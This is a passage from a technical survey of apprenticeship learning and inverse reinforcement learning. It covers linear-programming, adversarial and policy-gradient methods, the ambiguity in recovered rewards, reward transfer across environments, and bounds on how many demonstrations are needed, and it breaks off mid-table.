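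In a smaller example, the expert has μ_E = (4, 0) and the only alternative policy has μ = (4, 3), where 4 is the maximum any policy can collect of the first feature. Both policies have a margin of zero, as does every mixture of the two, so a solver may return any of them. With a weight of ½ on each feature, the expert's return is 2 and the alternative's is 3.5. MWAL would choose the alternative in every round, because its multiplicative updates keep the second feature's weight above zero, which always gives the alternative the higher weighted return.

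A second linear program could break the tie by holding m at its optimum and maximising the sum of the surpluses. In the example, it would select the alternative policy. The sum weights all features equally, but the analyst can use any other positive weights without weakening the guarantee.

Under the L1-ball, ties are harmless if the learner can match μ_E exactly, because all optimal solutions then have the same feature expectations. If an exact match is impossible, the program minimizes only the largest mismatch, and a solver may return a policy with needlessly large mismatches on the other features.

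### Policy gradients for the worst case

LPAL's table u has one unknown per state-action pair, which is infeasible for a robot with dozens of joint angles. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (Ho, Gupta and Ermon, 2016) keeps LPAL's objective but replaces u with a policy that has a limited number of adjustable parameters, such as a neural network. The algorithm runs the current policy, finds the reward under which the policy's regret is largest, changes the parameters slightly to raise the return under that reward, and repeats. This works because, for a small change in the policy, the worst-case regret changes at the same rate as the regret under the current worst reward.

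For both the L2-ball and the simplex, the worst reward can be computed almost instantly from the mismatch μ̂_E − μ. The learner takes only one step for each reward, whereas MWAL solves a whole planning problem. The simpler of Ho and colleagues' two algorithms uses ordinary gradient steps, which are noisy. The other limits how far the action probabilities can move in one step and recomputes the worst reward as the policy changes during it, without running new simulations.

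Ho and colleagues' algorithm has a weaker guarantee than LPAL because worst-case regret is convex in u but not in a network's parameters. The algorithm may settle on a policy that small changes cannot improve, even though a very different policy would do better. On 64 by 64 grids, its policies reached at least 98% of the performance of LPAL's, which are globally optimal for the objective. With 65,536 states, it took about four minutes and LPAL took about ten. Those tests used exact gradients and a separate set of parameters for each state, so they are weak evidence of how often a neural network would get stuck.

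Ho and colleagues also trained networks to drive from 610 sensor readings and report that the results resembled the human demonstrations. The resemblance was rough in places, such as evasive driving, where the network averaged 110 km/h compared with the human's 150 km/h.

### GAIL: every reward, with a penalty

Ho and Ermon next removed the restriction to weighted sums of features. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, let the adversary choose any reward r but make it pay a penalty ψ(r), so that the learner minimises

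max over r of [(u_E − u)ᵀr − ψ(r)].

They also allow a bonus for randomness in the learner's actions, but used it on only one of their nine test tasks. LPAL is the special case where ψ is zero for rewards in the set and infinite for all others. If ψ is zero for every reward, the maximum is infinite unless u = u_E, so the learner has to reproduce all the expert's visits. With a few trajectories, most entries in the estimate of u_E are zero, so the learner would have to avoid every state-action pair missing from the data.

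Their algorithm, GAIL, uses a penalty between these extremes. Every reward must be positive, and its penalty is the average of

r − log(1 − e^(−r))

over the expert's state-action pairs. When we subtract the penalty from the regret and write D for e^(−r), the terms in r for the expert cancel, leaving

Σ u_E log(1 − D) + Σ u log D.

This is the objective of a classifier trained to tell the two agents apart, where D is its estimated probability that a given pair came from the learner. Finding the worst reward is therefore the same task as training the classifier.

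For each pair, the best classifier sets D = u/(u + u_E), which corresponds to a reward of log(1 + u_E/u). The reward is 1.39 if the expert visits the pair three times as often as the learner, 0.69 if both visit it equally often, and 0 if the expert never visits it. The learner improves its policy under these rewards, the classifier adjusts, and the process repeats. GAIL thus measures the distance between u and u_E by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only if the two are equal. It therefore aims at imitation, as LPAL does over the L1-ball, but it tries to match all occupancy frequencies instead of k feature expectations.

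In practice, D is a neural network, which partly replaces the features. A smooth network scores unseen state-action pairs by their similarity to seen ones, so the learner doesn't have to avoid everything missing from the demonstrations. But we can't directly determine which rewards such a network can represent, so the learner has no stated reward set over which its regret is bounded.

Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with the two earlier policy-gradient versions, which use linear rewards, one with the L2-ball and the other with the simplex, on nine simulated control tasks. On three classic small tasks, the linear versions mostly came close to the expert. On a simulated four-legged robot, they did worse than a policy that acts at random. GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on the harder tasks, and it matched the expert on a simulated humanoid. Ho and Ermon attribute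 the failures to the restricted reward sets. If no weighted sum of the features explains the expert's behaviour, they argue, a policy can do well under all of these sums without behaving like the expert. A good list of features might have made the linear methods work, but few people could write one for a walking robot.

GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of simulation. It took about as many simulated steps as the experts had taken to learn from the true reward.

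### Fewer unknowns than states

Using neural networks removes the convexity that makes LPAL reliable. Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2021), in *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, kept it by approximating the linear program. They move the flow constraints into the objective, where a multiplier v(s) weights any violation of the constraint for state s. The learner chooses u to minimize the total, while the adversary chooses the reward weights and the multipliers to maximize it. The adversary's side of this game is the program's dual, which has the same optimal value.

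To shrink the problem, Kamoutsi and colleagues write u as a weighted average of a few known distributions over state-action pairs, and the prices as a weighted sum of a few known functions of the state. The algorithm learns only these weights. At each step, it draws three transitions from a simulator, which must be able to start in any state, and adjusts the weights slightly. The number of steps needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the number of states. The candidate distributions could come from several imperfect policies that are easy to compute, which the algorithm would then combine into a better policy.

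The guarantee contains an approximation error that more computation cannot remove. This error includes the distance between the best u and the closest one that the candidates can form, multiplied by at least 4/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 the multiplier is at least 400, so a distance of 0.01 adds at least 4 to the bound. Kamoutsi and colleagues scale returns to lie between −1 and 1, so no two policies can differ by more than 2 and the bound would hold for any policy. Their only experiment is on a problem small enough for a tabular method. The method shows that LPAL's size is not an absolute barrier, but it depends on candidates that already come close to a good policy.

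### Learning without the transition probabilities

LPAL's flow constraints require the transition probabilities. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that a learner with access to the decision process can use demonstrations efficiently. It considers linear rewards with a bonus for random actions, and measures error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's and the learner's distributions over whole trajectories. It proves that the error beyond the smallest achievable with any reward in the set falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier error bounds for inverse reinforcement learning fell only as 1/√n, so ten times the accuracy took a hundred times the demonstrations instead of ten. The expert need not be optimal for any reward in the set, and the demonstrations need not cover every state. The improvement is smaller for returns,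 because a divergence of order 1/n generally guarantees only that returns differ by at most order 1/√n.

A learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities can gather experience by acting, but it has to explore, because it cannot judge the consequences of actions it has never tried. Viel and colleagues' algorithm, SOAR, splits its experience into batches, estimates the cost of each action from every batch, and acts on an optimistic combination of the estimates, such as the lowest. Actions the learner has rarely tried have widely scattered estimates, so they look attractive until it has tried them more often. SOAR's guarantee applies to any finite decision process, but the number of episodes it requires grows with the fourth power of the number of states. For a 16 by 16 grid with γ = 0.9 and an allowed loss of 1, that is about 10¹⁵ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. In experiments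 on simulated robots, adding a practical version of SOAR with neural networks to existing imitation algorithms roughly halved the number of episodes they needed.

Under some assumptions about the transitions, the number of interactions with the environment needed does not depend on the number of states. Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher (2024), in *Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDP without exploration assumptions*, assume that the rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in the same d known features. Their algorithm, ILARL, then needs on the order of d³/((1 − γ)⁸ε⁴) interactions for an error of ε, which is still about 26 trillion when d = 64, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1. An earlier method for the same setting also required every policy used during learning to explore all directions of the feature space, which many deterministic policies do not do. For episodes of fixed length H, a second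 algorithm needs d³H⁴/ε² episodes, or 2.6 billion for the same d and ε when H is 10.

Two more recent methods rewrite the regret so that the transition probabilities no longer appear. Let Q(s, a) be a policy's action value, the return from taking action a in state s and following that policy afterwards. Up to a scale factor, the learner's regret relative to the expert is the average of

- Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, learner's action) over the states that the expert visits, where Q belongs to the learner's policy; or
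- the same difference over the states that the learner visits, where Q belongs to the expert's policy.

The true Q is unknown because the reward is unknown, so the learner guards against every Q in some set, much as LPAL guards against every reward in W.

*Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) uses the average over the expert's states, which the demonstrations supply. Its algorithm, SPOIL, never acts in the environment. In each round it finds the worst Q for the current policy, then shifts probability towards the actions that this Q favours. If Q is linear in d features, the worst Q's weights point along the average difference between the features of the expert's actions and those of the learner's. The guarantee holds for any expert, but it requires every policy's Q to be linear in the known features. This is a much stronger assumption than a linear reward, because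 Q also depends on where actions lead.

Moulin and colleagues list the number of demonstrations each method needs, ignoring constants and most logarithms. MWAL, which is given the transitions, needs log d/((1 − γ)²ε²), and SPOIL needs d/((1 − γ)⁴ε²). With 64 features and γ = 0.9, SPOIL's figure is about 1,500 times as large. In an artificial problem with 500 states, 1,000 actions and only seven features, SPOIL imitated a simple expert and a neural-network expert equally well, while copying actions directly did poorly with the neural-network expert. Moulin and colleagues acknowledge that the problem suits their method, and that an environment can just as easily be more complex than the expert's policy.

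*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) uses the average over the learner's states. With this average, only the expert's own Q has to lie in the set, but the learner must ask the expert what it would do in states the learner has reached. The paper's algorithm, OVI, learns the policy one time step at a time, starting with the first. The states at each step depend only on the steps before it, so their distribution stays fixed while the learner works on that step.

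The table compares the assumptions and the required expert data, again omitting constants and most logarithms. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and ε is the allowed loss in return. For OVI, H is the episode length, the possible Q functions form a finite set of size N, and each episode's rewards add up to at most 1.

| Algorithm | Source | How the learner gets information | Main assumption | Expert data |
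|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOAR | Viel and colleagues, 2025 | Demonstrations and its own episodes | Finite states and actions | S²A/((1 − γ)²ε²) trajectories |
| ILARL | Viano and colleagues, 2024 | Demonstrations and its own episodes | Rewards and transitions linear in d features | d/((1 − γ)²ε²) trajectories |
| SPOIL | Moulin and colleagues, 2025 | Demonstrations only | Every policy's Q linear in d features | d/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) demonstrations |
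| OVI | Viano and colleagues, 2026 | Its own episodes and questions to the expert | The expert's Q in a known set | H⁵ log A log N/ε⁴ questions |

The paper on OVI also proves that in large environments with unknown transitions, knowing a set of rewards that contains the true one is not enough in general, even if the learner can question the expert. Assuming linear rewards therefore suffices for LPAL in large part because the transitions are known. The paper also proves that if the learner knows only a set containing the expert's Q and cannot ask questions, the number of demonstrations it needs must grow with the number of states or with the complexity of the expert's possible policies.

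OVI's bound is far too large to be practical. It comes to about 28 billion questions for ten-step episodes, four actions, a set of 24 million functions and an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence. In the experiments, OVI outperformed three other imitation methods with ten rounds of questions, and its lead was greatest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. Asking is easy when the expert is a program, such as a large model that a smaller one has to imitate, but harder when the expert is a human driver, who would have to say what to do in a situation the learner has just steered into.

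## What is learned about the reward itself

LPAL returns a policy rather than a reward, but a linear programming solver also computes a multiplier for each constraint, which measures how fast the optimum changes as the constraint loosens. In the L1-ball version, the multipliers on the feature inequalities give the adversary's weights w, and those on the flow constraints give a value for each state. An analyst can therefore get a reward from the solution without extra computation, but that reward may have little to do with what the expert wants.

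### The dual problem

If the adversary moves first, it looks for the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best policy. That is, it solves

max over w ∈ W of [w·μ_E − max over π of w·μ].

The bracket is the expert's shortfall with its sign reversed. To turn this into a linear program, replace the inner maximum with a planning program whose unknowns are the state values v(s):

minimise p₀ᵀv − w·μ_E

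subject to v(s) ≥ (Φw)(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every s and a, and w ∈ W.

The constraints keep v(s) at or above the best return available from s, and minimising p₀ᵀv lowers it to the best return from the starting distribution. Subtracting the expert's return, w·μ_E, gives the expert's shortfall.

Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2024) start from this problem, with weights in the L1-ball, in *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm*. They note that if the expert is optimal for some reward in the set, the solutions are exactly the rewards for which the expert is optimal. Junca and Leiva prove this for any convex set of costs and point out that apprenticeship learning then picks an arbitrary member of the solution set.

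The expert's smallest shortfall over the simplex equals v*, the learner's guaranteed margin over the expert, so if v* is positive, no reward in the simplex makes the expert optimal. In the earlier example, policies A, B and C have feature expectations (4, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 3), and the expert has μ_E = (2, 2). The expert's shortfall is max(4w₁, 4w₂, 3) − 2. Its minimum is 1, the value of v* found earlier, and it is reached for every w₁ between ¼ and ¾.

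### Zero weights and sampling noise

Over the L1-ball, the zero vector is a solution whenever some policy achieves μ_E, so a learner can match the expert perfectly and recover a reward of zero everywhere. The shortfall is never negative, because no policy can beat the optimum, and it is 0 at w = 0, because every policy then returns 0. The solver's multipliers still sum to 1, but the solver can put equal multipliers on the two opposite inequalities for a feature, and these cancel in w.

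In the example, the expert is optimal only when the two weights are equal and not positive. The solutions are therefore the weights (−c, −c) with 0 ≤ c ≤ ½, and a solver may return any of them.

Suppose the learner has only an estimate of μ_E from a few trajectories. If the estimate is (2.1, 2.1), it lies inside the triangle ABC. For every nonzero w, some policy then scores higher than the estimate, so w = 0 is the only solution. If the estimate is (1.9, 1.9), it lies just outside the triangle. No policy matches it, the worst-case regret is 0.1, and the only solution is w = (−½, −½). The learner's feature expectations differ only slightly between the two cases, (2.1, 2.1) and (2, 2), but the weights go from zero to the largest norm the ball allows.

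Noise can also change the direction of the weights. If the expert follows A, then μ_E = (4, 0). The dual returns the weights (1, 0), which ignore the second feature, when the estimate of μ_E is (4.1, 0), and (¾, ¼) when the estimate is (4, 0.1). The expert is optimal under both sets of weights, and only the sampling error determines which one the analyst gets.

### Learned weights for five driving styles

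Abbeel and Ng published some of the weights behind their highway policies. The table gives the weights on collisions and on the car's five possible positions, rounded to three decimals.

| Style | Collision | Off-road left | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer lanes further right | −0.077 | −0.044 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.032 | −0.004 |
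| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.234 | −0.110 | 0.009 | 0.049 | 0.058 | −0.006 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | −0.106 | −0.005 | −0.057 | −0.039 | 0.093 | 0.008 |
| Off-road right, returning to hit cars | 0.108 | 0.000 | −0.049 | −0.067 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.009 | −0.011 | −0.277 | 0.813 | −0.510 | −0.015 |

Abbeel and Ng warn that their theory guarantees nothing about the learned weights, but find that they generally make intuitive sense. The collision weight is negative for the two drivers who avoid cars, positive for the two who chase them, and close to zero for the one who ignores them. Some preferences are missing. The nice driver was meant to prefer the middle lane to the left, but the weights for those lanes are almost identical.

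In every row, the five position weights sum to zero, apart from rounding. This would happen with any driver, because both of Abbeel and Ng's methods set w in proportion to the expert's feature expectations minus those of a mixture of earlier policies. The car is always in exactly one of the five positions, so the position feature expectations have the same total for every policy, and the five differences sum to zero. For the same reason, adding 0.05 to all five weights would make every position weight in the first row positive without changing any policy's ranking. The negative weights on leaving the road therefore mean only that the verges score lower than the lanes.

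Because of how w is constructed, the size of a weight is also a limited measure of how strongly the driver prefers or avoids a feature. A large weight means that the earlier policies still differed greatly from the expert on that feature, so its size may depend as much on the round from which Abbeel and Ng took the policy as on the driver's preference.

### Rewards that keep the expert near-optimal

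Instead of returning a single w, a method can keep every weight vector under which the expert is good enough:

W_ρ = {w ∈ W : max over π of w·μ − w·μ_E ≤ ρ}.

For ρ = 0, W_ρ is the set of weights that make the expert optimal, as in Ng and Russell's condition. A larger ρ allows for an imperfect expert. The set is convex, and the dual program describes it with linear constraints. A weight vector w belongs to W_ρ if some v satisfies the constraints on state values and p₀ᵀv − w·μ_E ≤ ρ.

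LPAL's adversary has no such restriction. Brown and colleagues object that it penalises whatever the learner does most differently from the demonstrator, even if the reward it uses completely contradicts the demonstrations. For example, with μ_E = (2, 2), the adversary may use the weights (1, 0), under which the expert falls 2 short of A. W_ρ excludes this reward for any ρ below 2. For ρ = 0, only the weights (−c, −c) remain, and under these A, B and the expert all return −4c. The learner can then follow A alone with no regret, whereas over the full L1-ball it had to mix A and B equally. The ROIL-P algorithm prunes the reward set this way before minimising regret.

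When ρ is positive, the condition does not rule out any direction of w, because the shortfall shrinks as w is scaled down. For ρ = 0.2, the weights (½, ½) fail the condition because C beats the expert by 1, but the weights (0.1, 0.1), which express the same preferences, satisfy it. Restricting w to the simplex prevents this rescaling, since the weights must sum to 1, but the set can then be empty. In the example, it is empty for every ρ below v* = 1.

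### Excluding rewards that fit every expert

The zero reward belongs to W_ρ for every expert, so a method that must return a single reward needs a criterion for choosing a different one. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) adds a linear normalisation constraint, which excludes trivial solutions and keeps the problem a linear program. The right constraint depends on the expert. In the example, requiring w₁ + w₂ = −1 leaves (−½, −½), the only solution of full size, but requiring w₁ + w₂ = 1 leaves no weights under which the expert is optimal.

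Renard and colleagues instead give the agent a bonus for randomness, equal to a constant τ times the entropy of its actions. The only optimal policy under the zero reward then chooses all actions with equal probability, so the zero reward no longer fits an expert who acts with a purpose.

The bonus also gives the weights a scale, but only relative to τ. Suppose two actions have the same consequences, but the first has a feature value of 1 and the second 0. If the feature has weight w, the agent takes the first action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w/τ)). An expert who takes it 90% of the time has w = τ ln 9, or about 2.2τ. With τ = 0.1 the weight is 0.22, and with τ = 0.2 it is 0.44. The analyst chooses τ, so the demonstrations cannot be used to determine which weight is right.

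The algorithm of Renard and colleagues improves the policy and the weights together, one step of each per round, using a simulator that can start anywhere. It needs on the order of 1/ε² simulated samples to find a reward for which the expert is within ε of optimal, apart from an error that remains if no reward in the set fits the expert well. It needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples for the best policy under that reward to come within ε of the expert's policy, measured by the difference in action probabilities. Neither result bounds the distance between the recovered weights and the true ones.

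### Starting from a guess

Junca and Leiva choose the reward nearest to a prior guess. Their approach comes from inverse optimisation, which looks for an objective that makes an observed decision optimal. They use costs instead of rewards, but the steps are the same. If the expert is optimal, they project the guess ŵ onto the set of solutions by taking the solution closest to it in Euclidean distance. In the example, the guess (−0.6, −0.2) projects to (−0.4, −0.4), and the guess (½, ½) projects to zero.

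For an imperfect expert, they minimise a sum:

α‖w − ŵ‖² + the expert's shortfall under w.

The guess (½, ½) contradicts an optimal expert with μ_E = (2, 2). With this guess, the result is still zero for α up to 1. It is (¼, ¼) for α = 2 and approaches the guess as α grows. Junca and Leiva leave open how to choose α.

The test case for the method is a shop that can store 15 units and faces an average demand of 10. The expert overestimated the cost of holding stock and so kept too little.

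| | Cost to order a unit | Cost to hold a unit | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 3 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Values the expert acted on | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Prior guess | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Recovered with α = 0.1 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 14.1 |

The learner's policy differed from the optimal one only at the five highest stock levels, but there is much weaker evidence that it recovered the reward. Most of the accuracy of the learned reward was already present in the initial guess. From there, the order cost moved towards its true value, the price barely moved, and the holding cost moved slightly away from its true value, towards the expert's mistaken one.

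On a grid with obstacles and goals, Junca and Leiva supplied a guess that correctly marked a random half of the obstacles and a random half of the goals. A moderate α brought the learned costs closer to the true ones, but the policies for α = 0.001 and α = 0.005 closely resembled the policy learned without a guess. The learned reward can therefore become considerably more or less accurate while the learner's behaviour stays much the same.

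### Averaging over the feasible rewards

An analyst with no guess at the reward might average over all rewards that fit. A policy's return is linear in the reward, so its average return over many rewards equals its return under their average. The analyst can therefore minimize average loss by planning for the average reward, or centroid. Lazzati and Metelli derive a formula for it.

The average depends on how the analyst bounds and weights the feasible rewards. A common choice is to give equal weight to every reward whose entries lie between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this choice is biased towards some policies before the learner has seen any demonstration, because those policies can be optimal for a larger share of these rewards than other policies are. They instead bound the value of each state and the loss from each suboptimal action. Every deterministic policy is then optimal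 for an equal share of the rewards in the expert's environment, though not necessarily in a new one.

For an optimal expert with one fixed action per state, the centroid, after rescaling, gives

- 1 to the expert's action in each state the expert visits,
- 0 to every other action in those states, and
- 1/A to every action elsewhere, where A is the number of actions.

For an expert who follows the maximum-entropy model and can reach every state, it is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities.

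These rewards are easy to estimate. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the learner knows the centroid exactly once the data include every state the expert visits. If there are 100 such states and each has at least a 5% chance of appearing in a trajectory, the bound guarantees that about 152 trajectories suffice at 95% confidence, provided each is long enough. The learner does not need to know the transitions.

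But the first formula is also the trivial reward that fits any expert with fixed actions, and averaging does not make it more informative about the expert's goals. Lazzati and Metelli planned with this reward on a 10 by 10 grid after reversing the effects of the arrow actions. The expert had moved right for a few steps and then stopped. The agent tried to repeat the expert's actions in the states where the expert had taken them, even though pressing "right" now moved it left. This is sensible if the expert cared about the actions themselves, but if the expert wanted to reach a cell on the right, it takes the agent away from that cell.

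### Estimating the set from recorded data

The methods so far assume that the learner knows the transition probabilities, has a simulator, or has enough data to cover the expert's states. In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues estimate the feasible rewards from N recorded trajectories alone. They use these trajectories to estimate both the expert's occupancy frequencies and the transition probabilities. The expert's true behaviour might slightly violate flow constraints built from these estimates, so they replace the equations with inequalities that leave some slack. They also allow the expert a small shortfall, as ρ does in W_ρ.

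With high probability, the expert is then near-optimal for every reward in the estimated set, compared with policies that visit each of the expert's state-action pairs at most B times as often as the expert does. The error is of order B√(|S||A|/N), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states, four actions, B = 10 and returns between −1 and 1, N has to be about 30 million for the main term of the bound to fall to 0.1 at 85% confidence.

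A large allowed shortfall admits rewards under which the expert does poorly, but Kim and colleagues warn that one too close to zero can leave only trivial rewards. This happens in the three-policy example, where the estimate (2.1, 2.1) with no allowed shortfall leaves only w = 0.

The method selects the reward in the set that maximises the gap between the expert's return and that of a policy known to be poor, such as one that acts at random. In the example, a policy that picks A, B or C with equal probability has feature expectations (7/3, 7/3). Under the weights (−c, −c), the expert beats it by 2c/3, so the method selects c = ½. If the analyst used A as the poor policy, the gap would be zero for every c, and the method could not determine c.

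People's judgements can narrow the set further by adding evidence about the reward that the expert's behaviour alone does not contain. If someone prefers one recorded trajectory to another, Kim and colleagues add a linear constraint that the preferred trajectory must earn at least as much reward as the other, up to a stated slack.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

Sometimes nobody can demonstrate the task well, but several people can each do part of it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* sets a bound on how suboptimal each demonstrator may be, and keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator is within their bound. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but cannot enlarge it.

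Suppose the weights lie in the simplex, one demonstrator follows A and another follows B, and each is at most 1 short of optimal. C returns 3 under any such weights and A returns 4w₁, so A can be within 1 of optimal only if w₁ ≥ ½. Likewise, B requires w₂ ≥ ½. Only (½, ½) satisfies both conditions, and under these weights the best policy is C, which neither demonstrator followed. If each demonstrator were at most 0.9 short of optimal, no weights would satisfy both conditions.

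The paper proves two results of this kind, both assuming that the bounds do not exclude the true rewards. If some mixture of the demonstrators is nearly optimal, then the optimal policy is also nearly optimal under every reward that satisfies the bounds. The same can hold without any good demonstrator, if each misleading reward violates at least one demonstrator's bound.

In one experiment, an agent had to cross a 20 by 20 grid with 20 shortcut portals, and each demonstrator knew only one portal. With one demonstrator, the truly optimal policy fell 0.389 short of the best return under the recovered reward. With 20 demonstrators, the gap shrank to 0.043. For a maximum-entropy method, which fits one reward to the pooled data, the gap barely shrank, from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method treats the demonstrators' frequent behavior as desirable.

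A second experiment used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to learn a measure of how good each action is. Each of five demonstrators could use one arithmetic tool correctly and made errors with the other four. The learned measure ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, worse than the 50% expected from a constant reward.

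The weak point is that an analyst will rarely know the bounds. The paper suggests starting with loose bounds and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data. This is reasonable if the analyst has an independent measure of performance, but anyone with such a measure already knows a good deal about the reward.

### What one environment leaves open

More data from the same environment can remove sampling error, but not every ambiguity. Scaling and constants are familiar examples. Potential shaping is another: take any function h of the state and add

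γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

to the reward for action a in state s. Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel in pairs, since each state's h enters once on arrival and leaves once on departure. Only −h(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, and no demonstration in that environment can reveal the difference.

In the two rooms, let the true reward be 1 per step in the right room, with γ = 0.9. Setting h to 0 in the left room and 10 in the right gives a very different reward.

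| Room | Action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Go left | 0 | 0 |
| Left | Go right | 0 | 9 |
| Right | Go left | 1 | −9 |
| Right | Go right | 1 | 0 |

If the agent starts on the left, every policy has the same return under both rewards. For example, "always go right" has a return of 9 under each, but the shaped reward gives it all in one step while the true reward spreads it over several.

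A linear method can have this ambiguity only if its features can express the added terms. A method with one feature per room cannot express them, because the terms depend on the action unless h is constant. In general, an analyst cannot distinguish w from w + δ if δ·μ is the same for every policy in the environment. This happens in the driving simulator, for example, when δ adds the same amount to all five position weights.

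Even with a short list of features, many rewards can make the same policy optimal. If an optimal expert follows A, the weights could lie anywhere in a cone that includes (1, 0) and (¾, ¼), and unlimited demonstrations of A would not narrow that cone.

### A recovered reward under new dynamics

None of this matters while the learner stays in the expert's environment and the recovered reward ranks policies as the true one does. It can matter when someone uses the reward in a different environment. Suppose the two rooms are rewired so that "go right" leads left and "go left" leads right. The best policy under the true reward presses "go left" and earns 9 when it starts on the left. The shaped reward gives 9 for every press of "go right" in the left room, which now keeps the agent there. A learner that plans with the shaped reward therefore gets a shaped return of 90 but a true return of 0.

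*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of assumptions about the expert, the recovered reward need not have the same optimal policies as the true reward when the transitions change. A method also cannot guarantee transfer to a different discount factor if potential shaping does not change the behaviour the method models.

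A small change in discounting can be enough to make the learner choose the wrong room. Let h be −10 in the right room instead of 10. Going right from the left room then gives a reward of −9, and each later step on the right gives 2. With γ = 0.9, going right and staying there returns −9 + 18 = 9, which is the true return. With γ = 0.8, it returns −9 + 8 = −1, so the learner stays on the left and forgoes a true return of 4. If h is −100, the learner stays on the left even with γ = 0.89.

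Even without shaping, a difference between two weight vectors that was harmless in the original environment can matter when new policies become available. Suppose a new environment offers two policies with feature expectations (5, 0) and (3, 8). The first is better under the weights (1, 0), by 5 to 3, but the second is better under (¾, ¼), by 4.25 to 3.75. Both weight vectors fit an expert who follows A, and in the earlier example an error of only 0.1 in the estimated feature expectations was enough to switch from one to the other.

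### Demonstrations from several environments

Observing experts who share a reward but act in different environments can resolve ambiguities that remain with a single environment. Suppose that experts act in the two rooms both before and after the rewiring, and that each follows the maximum-entropy model, so that its action probabilities determine the reward up to shaping. A change to the reward then leaves the action probabilities the same in both environments only if it is a shaping term under both sets of transitions. Comparing the four state-action pairs shows that h must then be equal in the two rooms, so the reward is determined up to an added constant.

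*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives general conditions under which such experts determine the reward up to a constant. It also gives a weaker condition that is necessary and sufficient for the learner to act optimally in a new environment without fully identifying the reward. Some parts of a reward can still remain hidden. If the state includes something the agent cannot control, such as the weather, a bonus for sunny days raises every policy's return equally and so does not affect anyone's behaviour.

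With finite data, transfer can only be approximate. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a recovered reward as ε-transferable to a set of transition laws if planning with it yields a true return within ε of the optimum under every law in the set. It analyzes how close to optimal every expert must be under the recovered reward to ensure this. The experts' environments must also differ enough. If two environments are nearly identical, the same shaping terms nearly cancel in both, and sampling error can hide what remains.

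Demonstrations are hard to collect, so it helps to choose the environments well. The algorithm in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* first cycles through all the available dynamics to get a reliable estimate, then collects demonstrations where they should most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward. Its bound on the amount of data needed holds for transfer to any dynamics, and the rate does not depend on the number of available environments. In experiments, it needed significantly fewer demonstrations. The approach is harder to apply to drivers on public roads, but it suits simulators, where an engineer can change the friction of a floor or the mass of a robot's arm between demonstrations.

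## Errors from few demonstrations and from missing features

LPAL uses an estimate, μ̂_E, of the expert's feature expectations. More and longer demonstrations make this estimate more accurate, but they don't help if the expert cares about something the features don't measure.

### From estimation error to regret

Let η be the largest error in any single feature, so that ‖μ̂_E − μ_E‖∞ = η. Over the L1-ball, LPAL returns the policy whose feature expectations μ lie closest to μ̂_E in the same norm. By the triangle inequality,

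‖μ_E − μ‖∞ ≤ ‖μ_E − μ̂_E‖∞ + ‖μ̂_E − μ‖∞ ≤ η + η.

The learner can choose the expert's own policy, which is η away from the estimate, so the closest policy is at most η away. This gives the bound on ‖μ̂_E − μ‖∞. The worst-case regret is therefore at most 2η, the same allowance that Syed and colleagues prove for the simplex.

The factor of two is tight. Suppose the expert's policy has μ_E = (4, 2), the only alternative has (4.2, 2), and the estimate is (4.1, 2.1). Every mixture of the two policies is exactly 0.1 from the estimate, because the second feature is always 0.1 too low. A solver may therefore return the alternative, which differs from the expert by 0.2. The error can be nearly as large without a tie. If the alternative has (4.2, 2.01), the program has a single solution, which puts 95% of the weight on the alternative and differs from the expert by 0.19.

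### How many trajectories are enough

If each feature lies between 0 and 1, its discounted total over a trajectory lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of m independent numbers in this range can stray from its expected value:

P(|μ̂_E,ᵢ − μ_E,ᵢ| > η) ≤ 2 exp(−2mη²(1 − γ)²).

The chance that at least one of the k features is off by more than η is at most the sum of the k separate chances, a step known as the union bound. Setting this sum to δ and η to ε/2 gives the number of trajectories that keeps the regret below ε with probability 1 − δ:

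m ≥ 2 ln(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))².

Let δ = 0.05 and ε(1 − γ) = 0.1, so the learner may lose up to a tenth of the return from a reward of 1 at every step. The table compares the result with two published bounds.

| Method | Trajectories required | k = 64 | k = 6,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPAL over the L1-ball | 2 ln(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))² | 1,570 | 2,490 |
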